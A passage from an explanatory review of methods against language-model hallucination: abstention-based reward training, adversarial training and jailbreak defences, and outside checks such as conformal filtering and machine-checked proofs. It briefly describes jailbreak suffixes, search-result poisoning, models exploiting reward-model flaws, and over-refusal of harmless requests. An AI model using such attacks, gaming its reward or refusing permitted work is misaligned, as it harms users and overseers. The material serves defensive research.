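| TruthRL | 38.7% | 16.3% | 45.0% |

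Under both methods that gave no credit for declining, the model stopped declining and gave more wrong answers than the untrained model. R-Tuning reduced wrong answers slightly but lost over a third of the right ones. TruthRL removed nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers and lowered the share of right answers by only 1.4 percentage points, so the model must have been able to distinguish many of its right answers from its wrong ones.

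TruthRL also works alongside retrieval. With retrieved documents, it cut wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised right answers from 48.8% to 56.6%. On questions that almost no method could answer, the TruthRL model declined 84.5% of the time and was wrong the other 15.5%. Some of the other trained models gave wrong answers to nearly all of these questions.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identified a weakness in the three-outcome reward. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and every such group pushes the model towards abstaining. The model can end up abstaining on every question. All the responses in a group then earn the same reward, so there is no difference to learn from and learning stops. In one run, the abstention rate reached 100%.

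KARL bases the reward for abstaining on whether the model got the question right in any of a group of responses. If it did, it evidently can answer, so an abstention gets −1, the same as a wrong answer. If it didn't, an abstention gets 1. To keep the model from abstaining too much early on, a first stage of training on half the data gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so a group with no right answers has no effect on the weights.

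The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions. The last two columns show its score per 100 questions under the rule of Kalai and colleagues, with thresholds of 50% (a penalty of 1) and 75% (a penalty of 3).

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 | −127.2 |
| Reward for right answers only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 | −74.8 |
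| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 | 0.4 |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 | −7.4 |

KARL gives more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones, so it scores higher only when the penalty for a wrong answer is below 1.5 points. With a penalty of 3, TruthRL barely beats a model that declines every question and scores 0. That comparison is a little unfair to both methods, because neither trained the model for such a high penalty. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *TIAR* that a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile whenever the model is more likely right than wrong. Their method strengthens the incentive to decline on harder questions, but it recognised when to abstain better than TruthRL on only 17 of 31 test sets, in a single training run.

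Developers can raise or lower the threshold by changing the reward for declining. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention *a*, the expected reward for answering is 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability of being right. Answering is therefore the better choice when *p* is greater than (1 + *a*)/2. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tried several values of *a* with Qwen-3-4B on four-option questions from medical entrance exams, with "I don't know" as a fifth option.

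| Reward for declining | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

The results match the arithmetic fairly well. A random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so at a threshold of 25% the model should always answer, and it did. At the highest threshold, 82% of the answers it gave were right.

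But this caution also reduced the number of right answers. Before training, the same model with the "I don't know" option was right on 65.4% of questions and wrong on 27.3%, so the highest setting cut wrong answers by 17 percentage points and right answers by slightly more. That trade is worth making in medicine, where a wrong answer can do much more harm than an abstention, but TruthRL lost far fewer right answers for each error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points could be chance.

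The right reward for declining varies between models. With a reward of 0.3, the smaller Granite-3.3-2B from IBM declined every question. On open-ended mathematics problems, however, the same model almost never declined before training, so reinforcement learning had hardly any abstentions to reward, and it still never declined afterwards. Fine-tuning it first on examples of "I don't know" got it to start declining, but it also gave fewer right answers.

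### How often current models guess

All of the abstention experiments used small models. The best public evidence on leading models comes from *AA-Omniscience* (2025), in which the independent testing company Artificial Analysis introduced a test of 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. The test measures what models can answer from memory. A right answer scores 1 point, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0. At the test's launch in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best net scores were only slightly above 0 on a scale from −100 to 100.

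Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, drops questions that had become too easy. Even so, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum reasoning setting has a net score of 67, the highest of any model, with 79% of its answers right. Models do about equally well on the published and unpublished questions, so there is little sign that they have memorised the published ones.

The test also reports a hallucination rate, which is easy to misread. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a correct one. The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that aren't correct, including abstentions and partial answers.

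Claude Fable 5.2 answers about 79% of questions correctly and has a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so the model gets about 12% wrong, and the remaining 9% are abstentions or partial answers. Its hallucination rate is therefore 12/(12 + 9), or about 57%, even though it gets only about one question in eight wrong. A model that answered 99% of questions correctly and the other 1% incorrectly would have a rate of 100%.

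Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, has a rate of about 4%. It therefore gets at most about 4% of all questions wrong, which is at most about a third as many errors as Claude Fable 5.2 makes. But it must also give fewer right answers. Versions of Claude Fable 5.2 have the three highest net scores, from 64 to 67, so Gemini 4 Argon scores no higher than 64. A model with a 4% rate would reach that score with only about 66% of questions right. Gemini 4 Argon therefore gets at most about two-thirds of the questions right and leaves roughly a third or more unanswered or partly answered.

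A model doesn't need to know much to have a low rate either. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest, at 8%. Because Artificial Analysis tests finished models, its scores don't show which training method produced the low rates, but they do show that a leading developer can build a model that rarely guesses when it doesn't know.

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, which implies a confidence threshold of 50%. At a threshold of 75%, each wrong answer would subtract three points, and Claude Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 3 × 12, or 43. A hypothetical model that got 60% of questions right and had a hallucination rate of 4% on the remaining 40% would be wrong on 1.6% of all questions and score about 55. A hospital that wanted answers only above 75% confidence should therefore prefer the hypothetical model, even though it knows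 less.

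## The case for adversarial training: train on the inputs that cause failure

Ordinary training and the fine-tuning methods described so far improve a model's average performance over a set of examples. Advocates of adversarial training argue that an average hides rare failures. Training reduces the loss, a number that grows as the model's output gets worse. Suppose the average loss is 0.1 and the model fails on one input in a million, with a loss of 10. Fixing all those failures would lower the average by only 0.01%, so they have almost no influence on the weights. The training set may not even contain such an input.

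An attacker can search beyond the training set for inputs that make a model fail. In adversarial training, developers search for these inputs first and train the model on them.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

Adversarial training comes from research on image classifiers, which assign a picture to a category such as "horse" or "truck". In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) searched for small changes to correctly classified pictures that would make a network misclassify them. They found such changes reliably, and in some photographs a person could not see the difference. Random changes seldom cause these failures, which explains why ordinary testing had missed them.

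The same altered picture often fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data. An attacker can therefore build his own model, find pictures that fool it and try them on someone else's. Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples, but their search for them was too slow to be practical.

### How tiny changes add up

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) proposed a simple explanation. A classifier might multiply each feature of its input, such as the brightness of a pixel, by a weight and add up the results. It answers "cat" if the total is positive and "not a cat" if it is negative.

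Suppose there are 1,000 features, the weights have an average size of 0.01, and a picture of a cat scores 0.8. An attacker moves every feature by 0.1, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative. Each move lowers the score by about 0.001, so together they lower it by 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 1.0. The score falls from 0.8 to −0.2, and the classifier no longer labels the picture a cat. In general, the score shifts by ε × *m* × *n*, where ε is the size of each change, *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of features. With only 10 features, the same attack would shift the score by 0.01.

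Random changes of the same size would barely affect the score, because some would raise it and others would lower it. If all the weights were 0.01 in size, the typical shift would be only about 0.03. A classifier can therefore label a grainy photograph correctly and still fail on one that looks clean.

Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but software can calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel to make the loss rise. Goodfellow and colleagues used this in a fast attack, the fast gradient sign method:

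*x*<sub>adv</sub> = *x* + ε sign(∇<sub>*x*</sub> *L*(θ, *x*, *y*))

*x* is the picture, *y* is its correct label, θ is the network's weights and *L* is the loss. The sign function keeps the direction of each change and discards its size, so every pixel moves by ε. In one example, ε was the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. This change made GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, mistake a panda for a gibbon.

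The attack needs only one gradient calculation per picture, which made adversarial training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A network with ordinary training got 89.4% of the attacked digits wrong. After training on a mixture of ordinary and attacked digits, the same kind of network got 17.9% wrong. Training with random noise of the same size barely helped, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% in two versions of the experiment. So the improvement came from searching for hard inputs rather than from added variety alone. But when the adversarially trained network misclassified an attacked digit, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

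The linear explanation of adversarial examples is probably incomplete. It assumes that a network behaves like a weighted sum near a picture, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that the path from a picture to its adversarial version crosses many regions, each with a different linear rule. The attack still works, which is all that adversarial training requires.

### Training against the worst case

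Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise objective:

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(*x*, *y*)</sub> [ max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*) ]

In this formula, *S* is the set of changes an attacker may make, for example any change that moves no pixel value by more than 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as 8/255. The inner max finds the allowed change δ that produces the highest loss on a given picture. E averages this worst-case loss over all the pictures, and the outer min chooses the weights that minimize that average. Ordinary training uses the same formula without the max.

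Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with a method called projected gradient descent (PGD). One training step on a picture of a horse goes like this:

1. Shift every pixel by a random amount within the limit. A pixel with a value of 100 may end up anywhere from 92 to 108, so suppose it starts at 103.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss and move each pixel by 2 in the direction that raises the loss. The pixel goes to 105.
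3. If a pixel has left the allowed range, move it back to the nearest allowed value. If our pixel keeps rising, it reaches 107 and then 109, so the software returns it to 108.
4. Repeat the second and third steps. Mądry and colleagues used seven rounds when training on small colour photographs.
5. Keep the label "horse", calculate the loss on the altered picture, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

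In practice, the software does this for a batch of pictures at once. It uses the updated weights to attack the next batch, so the training examples target the network's current weaknesses.

The repeated rounds matter. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks against large changes from the one-step attack, the networks learned to handle that attack but had no resistance to PGD. The network's size also matters, because small networks trained against PGD gave every picture the same label, even though ordinary training could make networks of that size accurate.

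If the inner search always found the worst change, a very low loss would guarantee that no allowed change could fool the network on those pictures. But PGD, the method used for this search, might miss the worst change. To check, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of five pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, but it isn't a proof. Certified robustness, which replaces the search with a proof, belongs with the outside checks.

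TRADES, a method from 2019, gives developers more control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. It minimises the sum of two terms:

*L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + β max<sub>δ ∈ *S*</sub> *D*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x* + δ))

Here *f*(*x*) is the set of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels. The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered picture. The second measures how far an attack can move the network's output from its output on that picture. A larger β puts more emphasis on keeping the output stable, even if accuracy on unaltered pictures falls somewhat.

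### Results on CIFAR-10

The longest record of progress comes from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended classifiers using AutoAttack, with perturbations limited to 8/255. AutoAttack combines four attack methods and needs no tuning by the tester (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). A photograph counts towards robust accuracy only if the network still classifies it correctly under attack.

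| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Current leader (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

(The limit for TRADES was very slightly smaller, at 7.9/255.)

The first row gives the strongest argument for adversarial training. A network that is right about 95% of the time on ordinary pictures gets every one wrong when an attack makes changes that are hard to see. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues tested their defence against a 20-round PGD attack and measured a robust accuracy of 45.8%. The stronger AutoAttack has reduced that figure only slightly, so the defence has held up well against later attacks of the kind it was built for.

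But progress has slowed. Robust accuracy reached 65.87% by October 2020 and 71.07% in 2023. The current leader comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists it first. All 98 defended models that Bunzel took from this part of the leaderboard date from 2024 or earlier.

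Bunzel ranks another model first, which adds a filtering step to the RobustBench leader's network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. RobustBench ranks it second because a different attack lowered its score to 73.10%. Robust accuracy measured with any one attack is an upper limit, since someone may later find a stronger attack.

The leader also needed a lot of computing power. With a ten-round attack on every training picture, each training step takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million computer-generated pictures, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 for training. The run took more than 10<sup>21</sup> arithmetic operations. By the rule of thumb they use for language models, that is at least a fortieth of the computation used to train Llama 7B, a language model with about 7 billion parameters. The resulting model reached 74% robust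 accuracy on thumbnails in ten categories.

More computing power alone probably won't close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data and used the results to predict how robustness would grow. They estimate that it will level off near 90%, and that matching people would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. People also seem to level off near 90%, judging by a small study in which they classified the attacked pictures. The attack had changed about a tenth of the pictures so much that their original labels no longer fitted. A fair target is therefore about 90%, and the leader's 73.71% is closer to that than to 100% but still well short.

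### From pixels to words

Much of the work on adversarial training for language models aims to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce something its developers trained it to refuse. For example, adding a string of odd-looking tokens to a request for bomb-making instructions can make the model more likely to comply.

Finding that string is harder than altering a picture. A pixel can change slightly, from 100 to 102, but in text the attacker has to replace whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>90</sup> possible strings of 20. The attacker can use the gradient to pick promising replacements, but must then run the model to see whether they work, and repeat this many times for a single prompt. Doing this for every example in a training run takes a lot of compute.

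Continuous adversarial training avoids the search over words. A language model first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers that the rest of the model processes. These numbers can change by any amount, so PGD works on them much as it does on pixels. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real words, but that doesn't matter during training.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the objective of one such method, known as CAT, as follows:

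min<sub>θ</sub> { −α E[ log( *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>safe</sub> | *E*(*x*) + δ\*) / *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>harm</sub> | *E*(*x*) + δ\*) ) ] − E[ log *p*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*′ | *x*′) ] }

Here *x* is a harmful request and *E*(*x*) is its embeddings. δ\* is the change to those embeddings that makes the harmful response *y*<sub>harm</sub> most likely, within a limit on how far each token's embedding may move. The first term trains the model to prefer the safe response *y*<sub>safe</sub> even under that change, and α sets the weight of this term. The second term trains the model on ordinary requests *x*′ with good answers *y*′, because otherwise the easiest way to resist every attack would be to refuse everything.

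Fu and Wang studied why training against altered embeddings might protect a model from attacks made of real words. Their simplified model receives pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a linear rule and must predict the output for a new input, while an attacker alters some of the pairs. They proved an upper limit on the model's error when the attacker alters the original inputs. That limit gets lower as the changes to the embeddings during training get larger, which suggests that protection can carry over from embeddings to inputs. The proof covers only a simplified model doing linear regression, so for chatbots it is only a plausible explanation.

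The limit on the error depends on how strongly the model's embedding table stretches inputs in different directions, so Fu and Wang added a penalty for stretching some directions much more than others. In tests with six language models and six kinds of jailbreak, CAT with this penalty balanced resisting attacks and staying useful better than CAT alone.

### Giving hard examples more weight

CAT still averages the loss over its adversarial examples, so the hardest ones can have little influence. WARDEN, the method Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) present in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replaces this average with τ log E[exp(*L*/τ)], which gives more weight to examples with a high loss. If four examples have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 5, an ordinary average gives each 25% of the weight, while WARDEN with τ = 2 gives the hardest one 71%. A smaller τ shifts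 even more weight to the hardest example, and WARDEN adjusts τ during training.

Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to several existing methods, including CAT and the related method CAPO. They tested the models with plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people and two kinds of automated attack. The table shows the average share of attacks that succeeded and the share of simple harmless requests that the model handled properly. All WARDEN results are from the version that recalculates the weighting at every step.

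| Model and method | Attacks: no adversarial training | Attacks: method alone | Attacks: with WARDEN | Harmless requests: method alone | Harmless requests: with WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 85.0% | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 85.6% | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 5.0% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

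On Mistral-7B, CAT alone reduced the attack success rate from 85% to 10%, so continuous training accounted for most of the improvement. WARDEN helped most where the existing method had left many weaknesses, as CAPO did on Mistral-7B. Llama-3-8B already resisted most of these attacks, and neither method made much difference.

The Zephyr result is much less impressive than its attack rate suggests, because the model handled only 19 of 40 harmless requests properly. Some of its apparent robustness probably came from refusing too much. Another version of WARDEN stopped every attack on Llama-3-8B, but the model handled only 65% of harmless requests properly. The attack tests used only 40 harmful requests, so differences of a few points mean little. Zhang and colleagues add that giving extra weight to known hard examples does not guarantee resistance to very different attacks.

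Many language models now accept pictures, so attackers can again alter pixels. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) found in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* that adversarial training made a standard model worse on both ordinary and attacked pictures. When they first gave the model a vision component that had already gone through large-scale adversarial training, adversarial training of the whole system raised its accuracy on questions about attacked pictures by 4.3%. The method seems to need sound visual features to build on, so developers may not be able to add it at the end.

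Malik and colleagues also found a defence that needs less computation. They randomly transformed each picture before passing it to a standard model, which raised accuracy under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models. This worked against attackers who knew the model's weights but not how the pictures were transformed. The case for adversarial training is stronger when the attacker knows the whole system.

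### What it does for missing facts

Adversarial training targets brittleness and does not directly fix missing facts. Goodfellow and colleagues describe the method as copying labels from nearby points, so an altered picture of a horse keeps the label "horse". The model learns to apply answers it already has to more inputs, but the method adds no new answers to the training data. If that data gives Bernardo Silva's club as Manchester City, training on a thousand rewordings of a question about his club would make the model give that outdated answer more consistently.

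Results from Zhang and colleagues fit this. They also tested their models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Across four models and all the training methods, no adversarially trained version scored more than 0.4 points above its original model, and most scored lower.

Adversarial training could still reduce the hallucinations that come from brittleness. For example, training on altered riddles might fix the wrong answer about feathers and lead. Attackers can also alter a picture to make a model describe things that aren't there, and adversarial training should make this harder.

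Adversarial training can also help indirectly, by protecting the search that supplies a chatbot's facts. An attacker can try to get a false or irrelevant page into the search results by inserting the user's likely question into the page, since the repeated words may raise its score. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, trained retrievers and rerankers against this and several other attacks, including token swaps and changes to the embeddings. Success is easier to define for search than for a chatbot's answers, because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one.

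Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Combining methods gave stronger protection, sometimes even against an attack that one of the single methods had targeted, and also made the models better at their ordinary task. Tamber and colleagues had similar success with reward models, which score a language model's answers during fine-tuning. The more robust reward models made it harder for language models to earn high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Training on misleading passages applies the same idea to the language model itself, which has to cope with a bad page after the search has returned it.

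## The case for checks outside the model

Retrieval, fine-tuning and adversarial training all lower an error rate measured on a test. Advocates of outside checks argue that critical uses need a bound on failure, which a test average doesn't provide. They would treat the model as an unreliable component and build checks around it to catch its errors, preferably checks that come with a guarantee.

### What critical fields require

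Aviation has the best-known standard. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes how manufacturers can show that an airliner's systems are safe. A catastrophic failure, which usually means losing the aircraft, may have a probability of at most one in a billion (10<sup>−9</sup>) per flight hour. No single failure may be enough to cause a catastrophe.

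The International Federation of Airworthiness traces the figure to an overall aim of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours. If a large aircraft has 100 failures that could each cause a fatal accident, each one may contribute only a hundredth of that rate, or 10<sup>−9</sup> per flight hour. The limit therefore applies to each kind of failure, not to the whole aircraft.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, gives no such number. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness throughout their lifetime. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* lists the part containing Article 15 among those postponed. According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable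 now* (2026), that part will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI embedded in products. The delay gives Europe's standards committee time to publish standards on how to comply, and those standards may define "appropriate" more precisely.

Some critical fields also manage without a bound. Regulators approve medicines based on average trial results, and nobody tests a doctor on thousands of cases with known answers. But a doctor's mistakes affect only their own patients, while a fault in a model can recur in every hospital that uses it. The demand for a bound is therefore strongest when many people depend on one system and nobody reviews its output.

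### How much testing can show

Testing can put an upper bound on a system's error rate, but a tight bound takes an enormous number of trials. If a system fails on each question with probability *p*, its chance of answering *n* questions without failing is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After *n* answers with no errors, we can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/*n*.

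For example, 300 correct answers in a row show an error rate below 1%. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 correct answers in a row. If one error turns up, the test has to grow to about 47,000 answers. At ten minutes per answer, checking 30,000 would take 5,000 hours of expert time.

The bound also assumes that the samples are drawn at random from real use and that the system doesn't change. If a developer replaces the model with a newer version, the bound no longer applies, even if the new version is probably better.

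Reviewers make mistakes too. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, had people check answers against source documents sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, individual reviewers were right about 77% of the time, and when two reviewers agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If a model's error rate were 1 in 10,000, reviewers like these would make far more mistakes than the model.

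Testing cannot practically confirm the aviation figure. By the same rule, showing a failure rate of 10<sup>−9</sup> per hour takes three billion hours without a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand test aircraft flying day and night. Ricky Butler and George Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If engineers know only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they can give it roughly an even chance of running for another 1,000.

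Aviation therefore relies on more than testing. The FAA guidance also covers fail-safe design and controls on how engineers develop a system. The FAA considers the probability of failure impossible to determine for some evacuation equipment, so it accepts particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. Advocates of outside checks similarly argue that if nobody can show that a language model almost never errs, the system around it should keep one error from causing serious harm.

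### Long answers and combined checks

A low error rate per claim can still mean a high error rate per answer. If an answer contains 40 claims, each with an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 40 are right is 0.99<sup>40</sup>, or 67%, so about a third of such answers contain at least one error. For 99% of them to be free of errors, only about one claim in 4,000 could be wrong. In practice errors often cluster, for example when a model confuses two people with the same name. With the same error rate per claim, fewer answers would then contain an error, but those answers would contain more of them.

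Adding checks can lower the error rate quickly, but only if the checks fail for different reasons. Suppose a model makes an error in 10% of its answers, and each of two checks misses 10% of errors. If the checks fail independently, an error gets past both in 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%, of answers.

Now suppose a fifth of the errors come from an outdated document that both checks also rely on. Neither check can catch these errors, so they remain in 2% of answers. If each check independently misses 10% of the other errors, both checks miss the errors in another 0.08% of answers, for a total of about 2.1%. This is roughly twenty times the 0.1% for independent checks, which is what a developer would have expected after testing the checks only on other kinds of error.

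Butler and Finelli saw the same problem in systems that run several separately written programs and compare their results. Such a system is extremely reliable only if the programs rarely fail together, and confirming that would take as much testing as confirming the reliability of the whole system.

### Guarantees against altered inputs

Some methods provide a guarantee by proof instead of testing. Randomised smoothing does this for image classifiers. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter developed its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

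The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to every pixel in each copy, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label. If an attacker changes the original picture slightly, the new noisy copies are statistically almost the same as the old ones, so the vote can shift only a little. When the leading label has a large enough majority, no small change to the picture can overturn it.

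The size of the change that the system can withstand is at least

*R* = σ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, *p* is the share of noisy copies that get the leading label, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 0.5 and *p* is 90%, *R* is 0.64. To measure a change, we square the change to each pixel value, add up the squares and take the square root. The system has to estimate *p* by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance that the guarantee was wrong.

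On ImageNet, a large set of photographs, their classifier was right and provably stable against changes of up to 0.5 for 49% of pictures. A change of 0.5 is so small that an attacker who spread it evenly over the roughly 150,000 pixel values in a picture of the size they used could move each value by only a third of a step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so if the classifier mistakes a horse for a truck, smoothing may guarantee that it keeps making the same mistake when the picture is slightly changed.

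*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Chong Xiang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar way to protect retrieval from planted documents. In the simplest version, the model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and software picks the most common answer. Suppose eight of ten passages lead to the answer "Real Madrid" and two to "Manchester City". An attacker who replaces two passages can only narrow the vote to six against four, so the answer stays the same. Replacing three can force a tie.

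The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls no more than two of the ten passages. It also can't help when most genuine passages are out of date. Because the model processes one passage at a time, it does poorly on questions that require combining facts from several passages.

### Conformal factuality

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) introduced conformal factuality, a method that gives a guarantee about the claims in an answer. Software deletes the claims most likely to be false, using a cut-off set from examples that people have checked.

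Suppose a developer wants at least 90% of answers to contain no false claims and has 99 example questions.

1. The model answers the 99 questions. Software splits the answers into single claims, and a scorer rates how likely each claim is to be true.
2. People label every claim true or false.
3. For each answer, the software finds the lowest cut-off that would remove all the false claims. This is the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
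4. The software sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest and takes the 90th. In general, it takes number ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where *n* is the number of examples, α is the share of answers allowed to contain an error, and the brackets mean rounding up.
5. When a new question comes in, the software deletes every claim that scores no higher than this cut-off and joins the rest into an answer.

With a cut-off of 0.82, for example, the check might keep "he is a cellist" (scored 0.97) in a biography of Yo-Yo Ma and remove "he plays the flute" (scored 0.60).

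The method assumes that the new question and the 99 examples come from the same source in random order, which statisticians call exchangeability. The cut-off that the new answer needs is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 cut-offs, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th-lowest example cut-off.

The guarantee holds even with a poor scorer, but a poor scorer gives some false claims high scores, which raises the cut-off and makes the software delete more true claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that at strict targets the filter often deleted everything. An empty answer still counts as a success because it contains no false claims. The paper also found that a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another matched or beat large language models as a scorer, with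 less than a hundredth of the computation.

Stricter targets also need more examples. With 99 examples, any target above 99% leaves nothing in the answer. A target of 1 error in 10,000 answers needs at least 9,999 examples with every claim labelled.

The guarantee holds on average over all questions, so a system can meet a 90% target while getting nearly all biographies of famous people right and many biographies of obscure people wrong. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) describes a 2024 extension by Cherian and colleagues that gives guarantees for separate groups of questions.

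The weakest point is the assumption that new questions resemble the examples. Chen, Chen and colleagues set the cut-off using claims written by GPT-4, then applied it to answers from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The share of answers free of false claims could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods. Adding enough falsehoods to the examples restored the share to the target but left many more answers empty.

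Even a change of settings can break a conformal guarantee. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) studied a related method that answers each multiple-choice question with a set of options, which should include the right one 90% of the time. In tests of eight small models with the same settings throughout, the sets included the right option 90.2% of the time.

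They then set the cut-off under settings that differed from those in use only in how precisely the computer stored the weights or how much randomness the model used. The average fell to 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%. Developers often change such settings to save memory or money. They can restore the guarantee by calculating a cut-off for every setting they might use and applying the most cautious one, but the model then has to return larger sets of options.

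### Machine-checked proof

Mathematics has a much stronger check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that he had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof was 17 million lines long, too long for anyone to read carefully, and Claude, like other language models, can hallucinate.

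That didn't matter, because the proof was written in Lean, a language in which a small program called the kernel checks every step. The kernel accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier steps under fixed rules. If Claude had invented a false theorem, the kernel would have rejected its proof. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein, an outside mathematician, also confirmed it with his own computer checks, which he describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). He also checked a later version of only 76,000 lines.

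People still have to trust Lean's kernel and confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The statement is only a few lines long, so experts can check it by hand. The model's reliability affects only whether it finds a proof. A worse model would have produced more failed attempts, and Lean would have rejected them.

Few questions in law or medicine allow a check like this. No set of axioms determines whether a precedent applies to a client or whether a patient's rash is allergic. Simple programs can check parts of an answer, such as whether a cited case exists or a dose is within the permitted range. A person or another model has to judge whether the case supports the argument.

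### How well detectors work

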